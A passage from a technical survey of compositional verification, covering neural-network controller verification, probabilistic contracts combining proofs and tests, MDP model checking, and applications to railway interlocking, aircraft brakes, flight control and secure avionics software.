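General-purpose solvers struggle with this formula because the network is large, and neural network verifiers can't handle it because it includes the environment. Zhou and Tripakis therefore split it with an intermediate condition, which they call a bridge:

1. Inv and controller ⟹ Bridge
2. Bridge and environment ⟹ Inv at the next step

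A neural network verifier handles the first formula and a general-purpose solver the second. A bridge that describes only the controller's outputs can lose too much information. In the paper's example, a counter should go 0, 1, 2, 3 and then return to 0. The controller outputs −1 to add one and 1 to reset. The bridge "the output is −1 or 1" allows an output of −1 when the counter is at 3, which would take it to 4. The bridge has to mention the state as well: "the counter is at 0 to 2 and the output is −1, or the counter is at 3 and the output is 1".

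Their algorithm builds such a bridge automatically. It starts with all the states that satisfy Inv and calculates bounds on the controller's outputs. If these bounds are too loose to show that the next state satisfies Inv, it halves the range of each state variable and tries again on each piece. It also detects some false invariants by finding a piece in which every state leads outside Inv.

Zhou and Tripakis tested the method on networks that steer an object around a plane. Checking the whole formula at once with the solver Z3 took 52 seconds for a network with two layers of 32 neurons, and more than an hour for two layers of 64. With the split, every check took less than six seconds, even for two layers of 1,024 neurons and an object that might move only half as far as commanded. In one case the method correctly reported that the proposed invariant was false.

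Z3 is not designed for neural networks, so it is a weak baseline. A specialised reachability tool analysed 50 steps of the largest network (without the uncertain movement) in a few seconds. The invariant's advantage is that it covers runs of any length. However, Zhou and Tripakis supplied the invariant themselves, and the system had only two state variables. Halving each variable's range gives four pieces with two variables but 1,024 with ten.

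In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026), Daggitt and colleagues also verify a system with a neural controller, this time inside a general-purpose proof assistant. They report that only a compositional approach made this feasible.

### How large are the networks that tools can verify?

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN came first by proving or disproving 3,164 of them. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

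Most of the networks were small. Three tools solved all 186 problems about a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 13,000 parameters each, taking no more than about two minutes per problem. Some of these problems originally took days. For image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the best tool solved 160 of 200 problems.

The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million parameters. Its easiest problems allow just one pixel to change, so they are easier than the number of parameters suggests. The benchmark for transformers, the type of network behind language models, used two image classifiers with only 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. Each has two or three layers, and their designers simplified them to make verification easier. The largest network and the transformer sizes were the same a year earlier, according to *The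 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Competition problems have short time limits, so these sizes don't show what a verifier could do in a week.

Companies rarely publish the sizes of their strongest language models, but Kimi K2, an open-weight model released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is about 7,000 times as many as VGG16, 1.4 million times as many as the 110-layer network that CoVeNN cut into three, and 13 million times as many as the larger of the two transformers.

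Some tools can't yet analyse a language model of any size. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that supports many types of network, but not those that use attention, the central operation in transformers, or those that generate their output one piece at a time. The same team has started work on transformers, and *ZonoGPT* (Duong and two co-authors, 2026) begins to adapt verification to GPT models.

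For networks too large for a proof, Tumlin and colleagues offer a statistical alternative based on conformal prediction. Their tool runs the network on thousands of sampled inputs and calculates a set that should contain almost all its outputs. For an object detector, this took about two minutes per property. With 99.9% confidence, the set contains the output for at least 99.9% of inputs drawn the same way as the samples. The network can still violate the property on the remaining inputs, so any larger proof that relies on this result has to account for the probability of those inputs.

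## How do proofs, tests and assumed guarantees add up to one probability?

Suppose a carmaker has a proof for its brake controller, test results for its camera and a supplier's promise about its radar. To get one guarantee for the whole car, the carmaker has to express all three in the same form.

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines proofs, tests and assumed guarantees into one probability. It extends Scenic, a programming language for describing randomly varying situations, such as traffic in different kinds of weather. The tool gives each contract a probability and a confidence. A probability of 95% means that the contract holds in at least 95% of runs. The confidence accounts for the chance that lucky test results made this figure too high. At 99.9% confidence, the method has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of overstating the probability.

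The tool accepts three kinds of evidence:

- A proof that the proof assistant Lean has checked gives a probability of 100%.
- Tests give a probability that depends on the number of runs and failures. If n runs produce no failures, the bound at confidence c is (1 − c)^(1/n). For example, 1,000 runs without a failure give 99.3% at 99.9% confidence.
- For an assumption, such as a supplier's promise, the engineer supplies both numbers.

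Now suppose two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂. The first fails in at most 1 − p₁ of runs and the second in at most 1 − p₂. At worst these are all different runs, so both contracts hold with probability at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1.

This rule, called the union bound, holds however the failures are related. If one contract holds with 99% confidence and another with 95%, both hold together with at least 94% confidence. If the pieces of evidence are independent, the confidences multiply, so two confidences of 99.9% give 99.8%.

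### Automatic emergency braking

In the first of two studies, a simulated car has to stay more than 5 m behind the car in front.

| Component | Guarantee | Evidence | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | The measured distance is always within 0.1 m of the true one | Proof and tests | 95.59% |
| Control | The car brakes fully whenever the measured distance is too short | Proof | 100% |
| Actuator | Full braking reduces the speed by a stated amount | Assumption | 99% |

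The union bound gives 95.59 + 99 − 100 = 94.59%, with 99.8% confidence. A separate proof shows that the car keeps its distance if all the contracts hold. That proof assumes simplified physics and speeds of at most 5.4 m/s (about 19 km/h).

The perception system takes the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar's maker guarantees a reading within 0.1 m of the truth if the car in front is at least 1.8 m wide, and the laser's maker guarantees the same in clear weather. The camera has no guarantee. When both conditions hold, the radar and laser readings are both within 0.1 m of the truth, so the median is too. This proof covers about 35% of the simulated situations, however badly the camera performs.

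To combine the proof with tests of the remaining situations, Vin and colleagues introduce an operation called the weak merge. If the proof covers a fraction f of runs, and the other runs satisfy the contract with probability at least p₂, the combined probability is at least

f + (1 − f)p₂.

The tool draws a random situation and checks whether the proof covers it. If so, the tool counts the situation as a pass without simulating it. This saves time only if the tool can check the proof's conditions at the start of a run, as it can with the weather. In eight hours, the tool simulated 4,177 situations and counted another 2,152 as passes without simulating them.

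Eight hours of testing without the partial proof gave a bound of 91.55% at the same confidence, while 15 minutes of testing with it gave 93.27%. Vin and colleagues describe the 91.55% as the result of testing the whole system, but the published evidence shows that those tests covered only the perception system. The tests gave 92.55%, which the tool combined with the same 99% assumption about the actuator to get 91.55%. The study therefore measures the benefit of the partial proof but does not compare the method with direct tests of whether the car keeps its distance.

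The published test counts also conflict with each other. Excluding runs that the simulator rejected, 220 of 3,594 runs (6.1%) failed in the tests across all situations. If the proof is right that about a third of situations never produce a failure, the failure rate in the others should be about 9%. But in the tests of those other situations, only 197 of 3,643 runs (5.4%) failed. A difference this large is very unlikely to be chance. The simulated radar or laser may sometimes fail to meet its maker's guarantee, in which case the proof rests on a false assumption and the 94.59% is too high. The two sets of tests may also have differed in some other way.

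The bound also depends on how often each situation occurs. If the proof covered only 10% of drives, as it might in a snowy country, the same test results would give a bound of about 93%. The method is meant for systems with learned components, but this example has no neural network. Its simulated camera adds random noise to the true distance.

### An inspection drone

The second study, which Vin and colleagues added in a later version, is about a drone that must stay more than 1 m from a wall and the floor. The drone makes two estimates of its position, one from satellite signals and one from a camera combined with motion sensors. The contracts assume that the first is accurate to within 0.3 m when reception is good, and that the second is accurate to within 0.3 m when the wind is at most 6 m/s. The drone uses whichever estimate puts it closer to the obstacle, and slows down as it approaches.

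| | Situations simulated | Situations counted in total | Bound at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the whole drone | 1,752 | 1,752 | 99.61% |
| Partial proof and tests | 1,738 | 3,718 | 99.81% |

Here the baseline did test the whole system. None of the runs failed, so both bounds depend only on the number of situations counted. The proof covered 53% of them, which more than doubled the total for the same eight hours of simulation and halved the upper bound on the failure rate, from 0.39% to 0.19%. Lowering that bound to 0.01% would take about 69,000 situations without a failure. At the speeds in this study, the simulation would take 13 days without the proof and six with it.

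The higher figure depends on treating the supplier's promises as certain. The tool assigned a probability of 100% to the contract for the drone's motors and flight controls, but 99% to the car's actuator. If the drone's contract had also been assigned 99%, the partial proof and tests would give only about 99.3%, which is lower than the figure from testing the whole drone.

The time budgets leave out the work of writing proofs. The researchers wrote the braking proofs by hand, but an AI tool wrote the drone proofs in minutes. Lean checked both sets. If AI tools can write such proofs reliably, the effort of writing them will no longer be a good reason to rely on tests alone, at least for components simple enough to describe in Lean.

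### How guarantees erode

The union bound subtracts from the system's probability for every component that lacks a proof. The table shows the result when every component has a probability of 99.9% and an independent confidence of 99.9%.

| Components | Probability for the system | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 99% | 99.0% |
| 100 | 90% | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 36.8% |

To show with 99.9% confidence that a system of 100 components meets its specification in 99.9% of runs, we would need to show with 99.999% confidence that each component meets its own in 99.999% of runs. By testing, that takes about 1.15 million runs per component without a failure. Testing the whole system directly takes about 6,900 runs without a failure.

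If tests are the only evidence, splitting a system is usually a poor way to get a first guarantee. Splitting works better when most components have proofs, because a proof doesn't lower the overall probability. It also helps when developers often retrain one component, since they can keep the evidence for the others.

### When is the bound needlessly weak?

Suppose a camera and a laser both always fail in fog and never otherwise, and 5% of runs are foggy. Each sensor works in 95% of runs, so the union bound guarantees that both work in at least 90%, but they actually both work in 95%. The bound is lower because it also covers the case where the failures never coincide. An engineer who knew that they always coincide could use 95%.

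Knowing that failures are independent helps much less. For 100 components at 99.9%, independence would raise the bound only from 90% to about 90.5%. Failures this rare seldom coincide by chance, so adding their probabilities only slightly overstates the chance of at least one failure.

The bound can also be weak because breaking a contract is often harmless. One reading that is 11 cm out breaks the perception contract, even if the car in front is 50 m away, and the calculation then counts the whole run as a failure. Watson and colleagues similarly criticise contract-based methods in general, because these methods can't quantify how safe a system is when its contracts are not met. Their method follows the system's state after a perception error, so it doesn't count an error as a crash if the controller later corrects it.

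### Does the evidence have to be independent?

Vin and colleagues multiply confidences on the assumption that all the evidence is independent. That assumption can easily be false. They point out that one simulated run can supply evidence about several contracts. When contracts share runs, a lucky set of runs could make several bounds too high at once.

Assuming independence barely changes the combined confidence. The union bound works for confidences too. If each of two bounds has a 0.1% chance of being too high, the chance that at least one is too high is at most 0.2%, however they are related. The combined confidence is then at least 99.8%, compared with 99.8001% under independence. For 100 components, it is at least 90%, compared with 90.5%.

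An error that all the tests share is a much bigger problem. If the simulated fog is too thin, every test of every sensor may give too good a result. The confidence figures don't allow for this, because they cover only random variation in which situations the tool drew. Vin and colleagues limit their guarantee to the simulated system and leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

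### Putting the probability inside the contract

In ScenicProver, the contract is an ordinary one, such as "the error is always at most 0.1 m", and the probability is the share of runs that satisfy it. *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (Li, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2017) puts the probability in the requirement, as in "at every moment, the error is at most 0.1 m with probability at least 95%". A component either meets this contract or doesn't, so the ordinary rules for combining contracts apply, with no probabilities to subtract.

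However, as with the error bounds for single images, a 95% chance of being accurate at each moment can be a much weaker guarantee than a 95% chance of being accurate for the whole run. If the errors are independent, the sensor has only a 0.6% chance of being accurate throughout a run of 100 moments.

The main advantage is that some of these requirements become ordinary inequalities. Suppose a sensor's error follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The requirement "the sensor overstates the gap by at most 2 m with probability at least 95%" then means 1.645s ≤ 2, so s can be at most about 1.2 m. For linear systems with random disturbances, Li and colleagues translate contracts into optimisation problems that standard software can solve. Where no exact formula exists, they use a cautious approximation. Their examples include designing controllers for an aircraft's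 electric power network.

Probabilities can also appear in the assumptions. Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty*, give the example of a message that passes from a sender through a channel to a receiver:

1. The sender has a collision with probability below 10%.
2. If collisions have a probability below 10%, the channel broadcasts the message with probability at least 80%.
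3. If the broadcast has a probability of at least 80%, the receiver gets the message with probability at least 70%.

The whole system therefore delivers the message with probability at least 70%. Each figure already accounts for earlier failures, so the rule doesn't subtract them again. The same reasoning works if the probabilities depend on unknown network conditions, provided each statement holds for every condition in the stated range.

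Mertens and colleagues also show that such rules do not carry over directly to some kinds of uncertainty, such as a failure rate that could be 1% or 5% but nothing in between.

### Systems that have to make choices

The remaining approach requires a complete probabilistic model of every component, but it can calculate much tighter results than the union bound. The model is a Markov decision process, in which each state has a choice of actions, and the chosen action determines the probabilities of the next states. The usual aim is to find the actions that give the highest probability of reaching a goal, or the highest expected reward.

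Choices make such a model hard to split. Suppose a robot in a room can choose between two plans. The first gets it out through the front door with probability 20% and the side door with probability 40%. The second gets it out through the front door with probability 30% and the side door with probability 10%. The second plan is better if only the front door leads to the goal, but the first is better if both doors do. Analysing the room separately can't show which plan is better, so the analysis has to keep both. It can discard a plan only if another is at least as good for every exit.

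*Compositional Probabilistic Model Checking with String Diagrams of MDPs* (Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that does this automatically. A string diagram shows how the exits of each component connect to the entrances of others, including in loops. On a model of a patrol through buildings with 100 million states, the tool took 22 seconds, while the model checker PRISM, working on the whole model, had not finished after 20 minutes.

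Much of the time saved came from analysing identical rooms only once. When the researchers disguised some of the copies so that the tool had to analyse twice as many components, the time doubled. On a model of packets sent over a network, PRISM took about a minute, while the new tool took one to three seconds when it split the model into batches of packets. It ran out of time when it split the batches further into individual states.

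Keeping every useful plan soon becomes impractical, so Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs*, calculate upper and lower bounds on what the plans can achieve. But loops can magnify the gap between the bounds. Suppose that on each pass through a loop, a robot reaches its goal with a probability between 0.1% and 0.9%, starts the loop again with probability 99%, and otherwise fails. Its chance of eventually reaching the goal is then between

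0.001/(1 − 0.99) = 10% and 0.009/(1 − 0.99) = 90%.

An uncertainty of less than one percentage point in the component becomes an uncertainty of 80 percentage points in the system. Loops don't cause this problem for the union bound, because its probabilities already refer to whole runs.

Two-way connections also made the 2024 method slow. On a grid of rooms with one-way doors and 110 million states, it finished in 17 seconds, while checking the whole model at once ran out of memory. On a grid with two-way doors and only 850,000 states, it did not finish in 15 minutes, while checking the whole model took 19 seconds. The 2023 study concludes that string diagrams are probably better suited to tasks that follow one another than to subsystems that run at the same time, such as a car's sensors and brakes.

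## Which engineered systems have been verified by parts?

Most experiments so far have used benchmarks, simulations or research prototypes. Engineers have also applied compositional verification to railway signalling, aircraft brakes and flight software, some of which has flown.

### Railway interlocking

An interlocking is the control system that sets train routes through a stretch of railway. Before letting a train enter a route, it reserves the route, locks the switches along it in the right positions and checks that no conflicting route is set. The safety properties are that trains never collide or derail.

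Haxthausen, Fantechi and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Compositional Verification of Interlocking Systems*, verify an interlocking by cutting up its track network:

1. Cut the network into exactly two parts. This may mean cutting several tracks at once, but no route may cross more than one of these cuts.
2. At each cut, give both parts a new border section to represent the rest of the railway, with a signal for trains entering and a signal for trains leaving.
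3. Check each part separately.

*Compositional Verification of Railway Interlocking Systems* (Haxthausen and Fantechi, 2023) proves that a railway network cut into two parts is safe if and only if both parts are safe. Cutting a safe railway network therefore never makes it impossible to prove safe, as cutting a neural network can.

The 2023 program repeats the cut until every piece is either plain track or a single switch with track on its three sides. There are only a few kinds of piece, and the researchers had already model-checked all of them, which took less than three seconds. For a new network, the program only has to show that it can cut the network into these known pieces, with no further model checking.

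| Network | Switches | Pieces | Checking the whole | Cutting it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish line with eight stations | 39 | 68 | 22,863 s | 1.5 s |
| Binche station, Belgium | 4 | 4 | 91 s | 0.5 s |
| Piéton station, Belgium | 12 | 13 | 49,813 s | 0.5 s |
| Tramway line | 12 | 12 | 43,184 s | 0.5 s |
| Flying junction | 16 | 16 | 62,172 s | 0.7 s |

The savings are the largest in any application described here, but they depend on the track having no loops and the railway not using flank protection. With flank protection, the interlocking sets a switch outside a route so that a train that runs past a red signal can't hit a train on the route. A cut must not separate the protecting switch from the one it protects, so some pieces would contain two or more switches and would need model checking again. The researchers tested the cutting program but did not prove it correct. The safety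 proofs cover a general model of an interlocking, not the software that a railway installs.

Limbrée, Cappart and colleagues (2016), in *Verification of Railway Interlocking*, developed another method in Belgium and used it to verify the configuration data of a medium-size station. Haxthausen points out that this method also requires verifying contracts between the pieces, whereas the Danish and Italian method uses added signals instead. Fantechi, Gori and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Verification of Railway Interlockings*, found the two methods essentially equivalent, with similar benefits. *Formal Verification of Railway Interlockings* (2025), by the Belgian rail operator Infrabel and the University of Florence, proposes a library of larger, reusable pre-verified pieces.

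*Kirigami, the Verifiable Art of Network Cutting* (Alberdingk Thijm, Beckett and colleagues, 2022) cuts computer networks into fragments to verify them, using assumptions and guarantees that the user writes for each cut. The solver ran up to a million times faster, but verification as a whole ran only two to eight times faster.

### An aircraft's wheel brakes

In 2011, the engineering standards body SAE published AIR6110, a worked example of how to develop an aircraft system safely. It describes the brakes of an imaginary airliner with eight braked wheels. The main hydraulic circuit takes electrical commands from a computer. If that circuit loses pressure, a selector valve switches to a second one, which the pedals control mechanically. An accumulator, which stores hydraulic pressure, backs up the second circuit's pump.

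In *Formal Design and Safety Analysis of AIR6110 Wheel Brake System*, Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues modelled the four successive brake designs in the AIR6110 document and added a fifth. The team came from Boeing and Fondazione Bruno Kessler, an Italian research institute. They used OCRA, a contract-checking tool that Cimatti, Dorigatti and Tonetta built when few such tools existed. The last design has 169 components of 30 types, with 142 contracts in temporal logic. One contract requires a valve to let pressure through exactly when it has pressure at its inlet and receives an electrical or mechanical command.

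OCRA checks that each component's contract follows from the contracts of its subcomponents. It then checks that a model of each lowest-level component satisfies that component's contract. The last column gives the time taken by the longest single check, which is how long verification would take if every check ran on its own machine.

| Design | Whole | By parts | Longest check |
|---|---|---|---|
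| 1: one hydraulic circuit | 57 s | 1,428 s | 440 s |
| 2: two circuits, two control units | 153 s | 103 s | 24 s |
| 2b: the team's correction of design 2 | 153 s | 34 s | 1.4 s |
| 3: one control unit with two channels | 159 s | 74 s | 11 s |
| 4: corrected design 3 | 159 s | 31 s | 1.8 s |

Splitting the verification was up to five times faster for four of the designs, but 25 times slower for the simplest one. For that design, nearly all of the time was spent checking that the contracts fitted together, and Bozzano and colleagues do not explain why this check took so long.

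The most useful result was the discovery of a design fault. In design 2 the accumulator sits after the selector valve, so a faulty accumulator can apply the brakes without a command. AIR6110 reports this problem only for design 3, after the engineers in its hypothetical example have already spent effort comparing control systems. Checking the whole model gave the same results as checking it by parts, so the discovery was due to the formal model rather than to checking it by parts.

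Splitting helped more with fault trees, which show the combinations of failures that can cause an accident. In design 4, for instance, no single failure causes the loss of all braking, but six pairs of failures do. The team launched 3,150 fault-tree computations on whole models, and 61 timed out after ten hours. With contracts, the tool produced trees for all the main requirements in a few minutes. These trees are overapproximations, so they can include harmless combinations, and the team could not measure how many.

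All of these results concern a simplified design in which hydraulic pressure is a whole number from 0 to 10, a wheel is either rolling or stopped, and the accumulator never runs out. The model also leaves out the aircraft's speed and the phase of flight, although the original requirements mention take-off and landing.

### Requirements for a flight control system

In *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System*, Backes, Cofer and colleagues (2015) studied a system that NASA designed for its simulated transport aircraft. Four flight control computers check each other, and each sends its own command to every actuator. The researchers described the system in AADL, a language for the architecture of embedded systems, and attached contracts to it with a tool called AGREE.

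AGREE puts the components in an order, so that they can rely on each other through the induction over time described earlier.

One of the original requirements was that the aircraft should still handle acceptably after any single failure. Acceptable handling is a pilot's judgment on a rating scale, so nobody could express it as a formula. The researchers instead proved that the average command to each actuator stays within limits however many computers fail. If k of the four computers still work, each multiplies its command by 4/k, and the failed ones send 0. If the largest normal command is H, the average is therefore at most

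(k × (4/k) × H)/4 = H.

This property is necessary for good handling but doesn't guarantee it.

The contracts contained 32 guarantees across five kinds of component. On a laptop, AGREE proved the contract of the whole system from those of the four computers in 7 seconds. Proving a computer's contract from those of its parts took 115 seconds, and one such proof was enough because the four computers have identical contracts. These times don't include the work of finding reasonable formulas for the English requirements, which took much of the researchers' effort.

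Writing and checking the contracts exposed several mistakes. One requirement set a computer's command to 0 after the command had failed. Another set the multiplier to 1 after the computer lost its data link to the others. If both happen at once, the formal versions require the multiplier to be both 0 and 1. Both the engineers who wrote the requirements and the people who formalised them missed this contradiction. AGREE found it with a separate check of whether any component could meet the contract for every permitted input.

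When a design failed to meet a requirement, the team often changed the requirement. In one case, the requirement specified one of two sensor values, but the design averaged them, and the experts decided that the design was right. Such a change may well be correct, but it makes the proof weaker evidence because the requirement no longer comes from an independent source. The analysis also stopped at requirements and did not cover the flight code.

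### From contracts to software that flies

Contracts describe what components exchange through their declared connections. In ordinary software, a faulty component may also overwrite another component's memory, which contracts don't cover. A proof by parts therefore applies to running code only if something prevents such hidden interactions.

HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, addressed this problem on two aircraft: a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, describe four layers of protection:

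- AGREE verified properties of the architecture, for example that the helicopter obeys a ground station only if the station has enough authority for the command.
- The team wrote new components in Ivory, a programming language that rules out common memory errors.
- The computers that communicate with the outside world ran on seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof that it keeps programs isolated except for permitted connections.
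- A tool called Trusted Build generated the final system from the architecture model.

Professional penetration testers attacked the aircraft before and after the changes, with access to the designs and source code. They broke into the original helicopter software within an hour. They found no exploitable vulnerability in the re-engineered parts of either aircraft. In flight tests, the helicopter also withstood an infected USB device and malicious camera software meant to change its route.

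These tests are better evidence about the real aircraft than any of the proof times above, but much of the software remained unproved. AGREE assumed the contracts of the lowest-level components, which the team had to support in other ways, such as testing. The team did not verify most of Trusted Build, and the helicopter's flight control computer ran an unproved commercial operating system. The requirements also exclude some attacks. An attacker who steals an authorised user's identity can issue any command, and the software cannot stop someone from jamming the radio.

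DARPA (2025) attributes the progress of formal methods to several factors, including faster processors and better solvers. Researchers also stopped trying to verify finished software and began developing code and its proof together. HACMS took this approach when it rewrote critical components, which helps explain why its proofs could cover running code.

A later programme, CASE, closed some of the gaps. Cofer (2022), in *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering*, describes a tool, HAMR, that generates the code connecting the components. HAMR also proves that every connection in the model has a matching path in the code and that the code has no other paths between components. Another tool generates small security components, such as message filters, with proofs that they meet their specifications. For the final demonstration in December 2021, engineers added wireless tablets to an avionics system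 and used such components to guard the connection. Older software ran without a proof inside an isolated virtual machine.

The current successor is INSPECTA, led by Collins Aerospace. Its plans included linking AGREE contracts to proof obligations in the source code (Collins Aerospace, 2024). The tool chain has a tool for each link, including Verus for proofs about Rust code and Isabelle for theorem proving (Collins Aerospace, 2025). But *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) reports a demonstration in which engineers had applied only seL4's isolation to the company's own mission software. The software ran unmodified on seL4 and completed a simulated surveillance mission with several drones. The proof of seL4 establishes limits on what that software can affect, but it does not cover whether the software makes good decisions.

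### Contracts drafted by a language model

Much of the effort goes into writing the contracts, which language models have begun to do. In *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering*, Tahat, Hardin and colleagues (2026) had a model turn the English requirements for an infant incubator into more than 40 contracts. The model also repaired the control software until it passed every formal check, which took less than 20 minutes.

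An earlier attempt with a general coding model ran for 33 minutes without finishing a single block of contracts. The researchers attribute the improvement to a set of reusable rules for translating English into contracts, which they refined using feedback from the verifier. The two video demonstrations used different versions of the model, which may explain some of the difference. The rules' worked examples also came from the incubator, the same system used for the test, so the experiment doesn't show how well the rules would work elsewhere. The researchers plan to try the rules on another system next, and to extend the method to Rust code on seL4.

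Somebody still has to check that the contracts mean what the English requirements meant, because the verifier can't.

### Exploring designs for spacecraft

Contracts can also be useful before there is anything to verify. Rouquette, Pinto and Incer (2024), in *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, used Pacti at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Caltech to compare designs for a small spacecraft that must meet an asteroid. They wrote a contract for each mission task as a set of linear inequalities, and Pacti combined the contracts into bounds on quantities such as the battery's charge.

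The parts can be tasks that run one after another, each with a contract stating what it assumes and guarantees. For example, a radio session might assume that the battery starts at least 50% full and guarantee that it uses at most 20% of a full charge. If the next task needs at least 35%, the contracts don't fit together, because the session guarantees only that 30% will be left. The engineers could shorten the session or recharge before the next task.

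The second study analyzed how fuel flow and altitude affect temperatures in an aircraft that uses its fuel for cooling. According to Space Insider's *Compositional Modeling Could Help Aerospace Engineers Work Around Design Bottleneck*, the analysis took less than three seconds, whereas a conventional simulation can take hours to set up and run. A simulation also needs a detailed model of every subsystem, and such models rarely exist early in a project. The contract-based analysis is only as accurate as the estimated bounds in its contracts, which later tests may show to be wrong.

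### What the applications have in common

| Application | Pieces | Main tools | What they established | Design or code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway interlocking | Track with at most one switch | RobustRailS | No collisions or derailments | Design |
| Wheel brakes | 169 components | OCRA | Five safety requirements, with simplifications | Design |
| NASA flight control | Four computers and their parts | AGREE | Bounded actuator commands | Design |
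| HACMS aircraft | Software components | AGREE, Ivory, seL4 | Control of authority, memory safety, isolation | Running code, partly proved |
| CASE avionics | Software components | AGREE, HAMR, seL4 | No undeclared connections; correct filters | Running code, partly proved |
| Infant incubator | Software components | GUMBO, HAMR, Logika | Software meets its contracts | Running code, example system |
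| Spacecraft and aircraft cooling | Mission tasks; cooling components | Pacti | Bounds on charge and temperature | Early design |

In most of these applications, engineers had already divided the system into parts, and the verifiers reused that division. Railways place signals where trains can safely wait, and aircraft makers buy subsystems from different suppliers. The existing division mattered to Backes and colleagues, who began writing contracts before they had descriptions of the interfaces and found, when the descriptions arrived, that many of the contracts were wrong.

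The boundaries between parts are also narrow. Only trains cross a cut in a railway, and signals control when they do. The brake valve has three inputs and one output. Aircraft interfaces are wider than they look, since a single actuator output in the NASA model contains 20 numbers, but they are still far narrower than a cut inside a neural network, which thousands of values can cross.

Most of the properties are local. Whether two trains can collide at one junction rarely depends on trains several stations away, and flank protection complicates verification because it makes one place depend on another. An aircraft's handling is not local, because it depends on the computers, actuators, airframe and pilot together. This was the requirement that the researchers had to replace with a weaker one.

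Some of the largest savings in work come from repeated parts. The railway method checks each kind of piece once and reuses the result on every line, and one proof covers all four of NASA's computers. The wheel brakes have 169 components but only 30 types, so they needed far less work than a system of 169 different components would have.

None of these proofs covers a neural network, and none models continuous motion in as much detail as the cruise-control proofs described earlier. The properties mostly concern commands, messages and permissions, which are discrete and easier for engineers to specify exactly. The list also includes only published successes, so it doesn't show how often teams tried to split a system and gave up.

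## What can still go wrong when every component proof is correct?

In the braking example, the contracts for the sensor, controller and brakes leave a margin of 1 m. The car can still hit the obstacle even if every component's proof is correct and the rule combining the proofs is sound, with none of the faulty circular reasoning described earlier.

### An assumption is false

The brakes' contract assumes a dry road. On a wet road, they might slow the car at only 5 m/s², so the car would need 40 m to stop from 20 m/s. In the worst case, only 26 m remain when braking begins, so the car would hit the obstacle at about 12 m/s (43 km/h). The proof is still correct, because the contract's guarantee applies only on a dry road.

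A run-time monitor checks an assumption while the system operates, but it may get its evidence too late. If it detects a wet road from wheel slip, it can't do so until the car brakes hard, and by then the car is already 14 m short of the distance it needs to stop. A rain sensor can give an earlier warning, though not of spilled oil. The car could then slow to 16 m/s, at which even the weaker braking is enough.

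Often a monitor can only estimate the probability that an assumption holds. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, combine such estimates. They verified a neural controller for an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and must stay 10 to 50 m from it. The proof needed two assumptions:

- The vehicle's position and heading are in a region from which verification succeeded.
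- The vehicle moves and measures as the model predicts.

Each simulated run had a 33% chance that a fin would stick. A stuck fin limited the vehicle's turns and broke the second assumption. One monitor estimated the position and heading from past measurements, and the other tested whether the last four observations were consistent with the model. Multiplying the two monitors' confidence estimates gives the confidence in the whole guarantee, so estimates of 90% and 80% give 72%. The multiplication treats the two assumptions as independent once the monitors' outputs are known.

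A monitor's score is how often it gives a randomly chosen safe case more confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing would score 50%. The combined monitor scored 82%, compared with 80% and 66% for the separate ones. On a second system, a simulated car that has to climb a hill, it scored 78%, compared with 70% and 67%. Combining the monitors helped on both systems, but the combined monitor still ranked about one pair in five wrongly.

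Overconfidence is the more dangerous error. When Ruchkin and colleagues sorted the underwater vehicle's cases into ten confidence bands, the combined monitor overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points in the worst band. Squaring its output removed this overconfidence but raised the average error from 11 to 24 points. For the hill-climbing car, squaring barely changed the overconfidence.

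These monitors could predict danger because a false assumption usually led to failure. When an assumption was false, the underwater vehicle stayed safe in only 6% of cases and the car in 18%. If an assumption is often false without causing harm, its monitor will mostly give false alarms.

Some assumptions can't be monitored. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a property may depend on hidden physical states or future behaviour, or may take too long to evaluate. For example, no monitor can check in advance that an obstacle will stay still. The paper recommends the Simplex architecture described earlier, in which a verified fallback controller takes over when the monitor raises an alarm. But the fallback has assumptions too. If it relies on emergency braking that assumes a dry road, switching to it on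 a wet road won't help.

### Components disagree about what a signal means

Suppose the car's sensor sits behind the windscreen, 1.5 m back from the front bumper, and reports the distance from itself to the obstacle. The controller treats this number as the distance from the bumper. Both components call the signal "gap" and measure it in metres, so a check of names and units finds nothing wrong. But the 1.5 m error exceeds the 1 m margin, so in the worst case the car has 0.5 m too little room to stop and hits the obstacle at about 10 km/h. Delay can also cause errors. At 20 m/s, a reading that was accurate when taken overstates the gap by 2 m if it arrives 0.1 seconds late.

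A units mismatch between two programs caused NASA to lose its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999. One program reported thruster impulses in pound-force seconds, and the other read them as newton-seconds.

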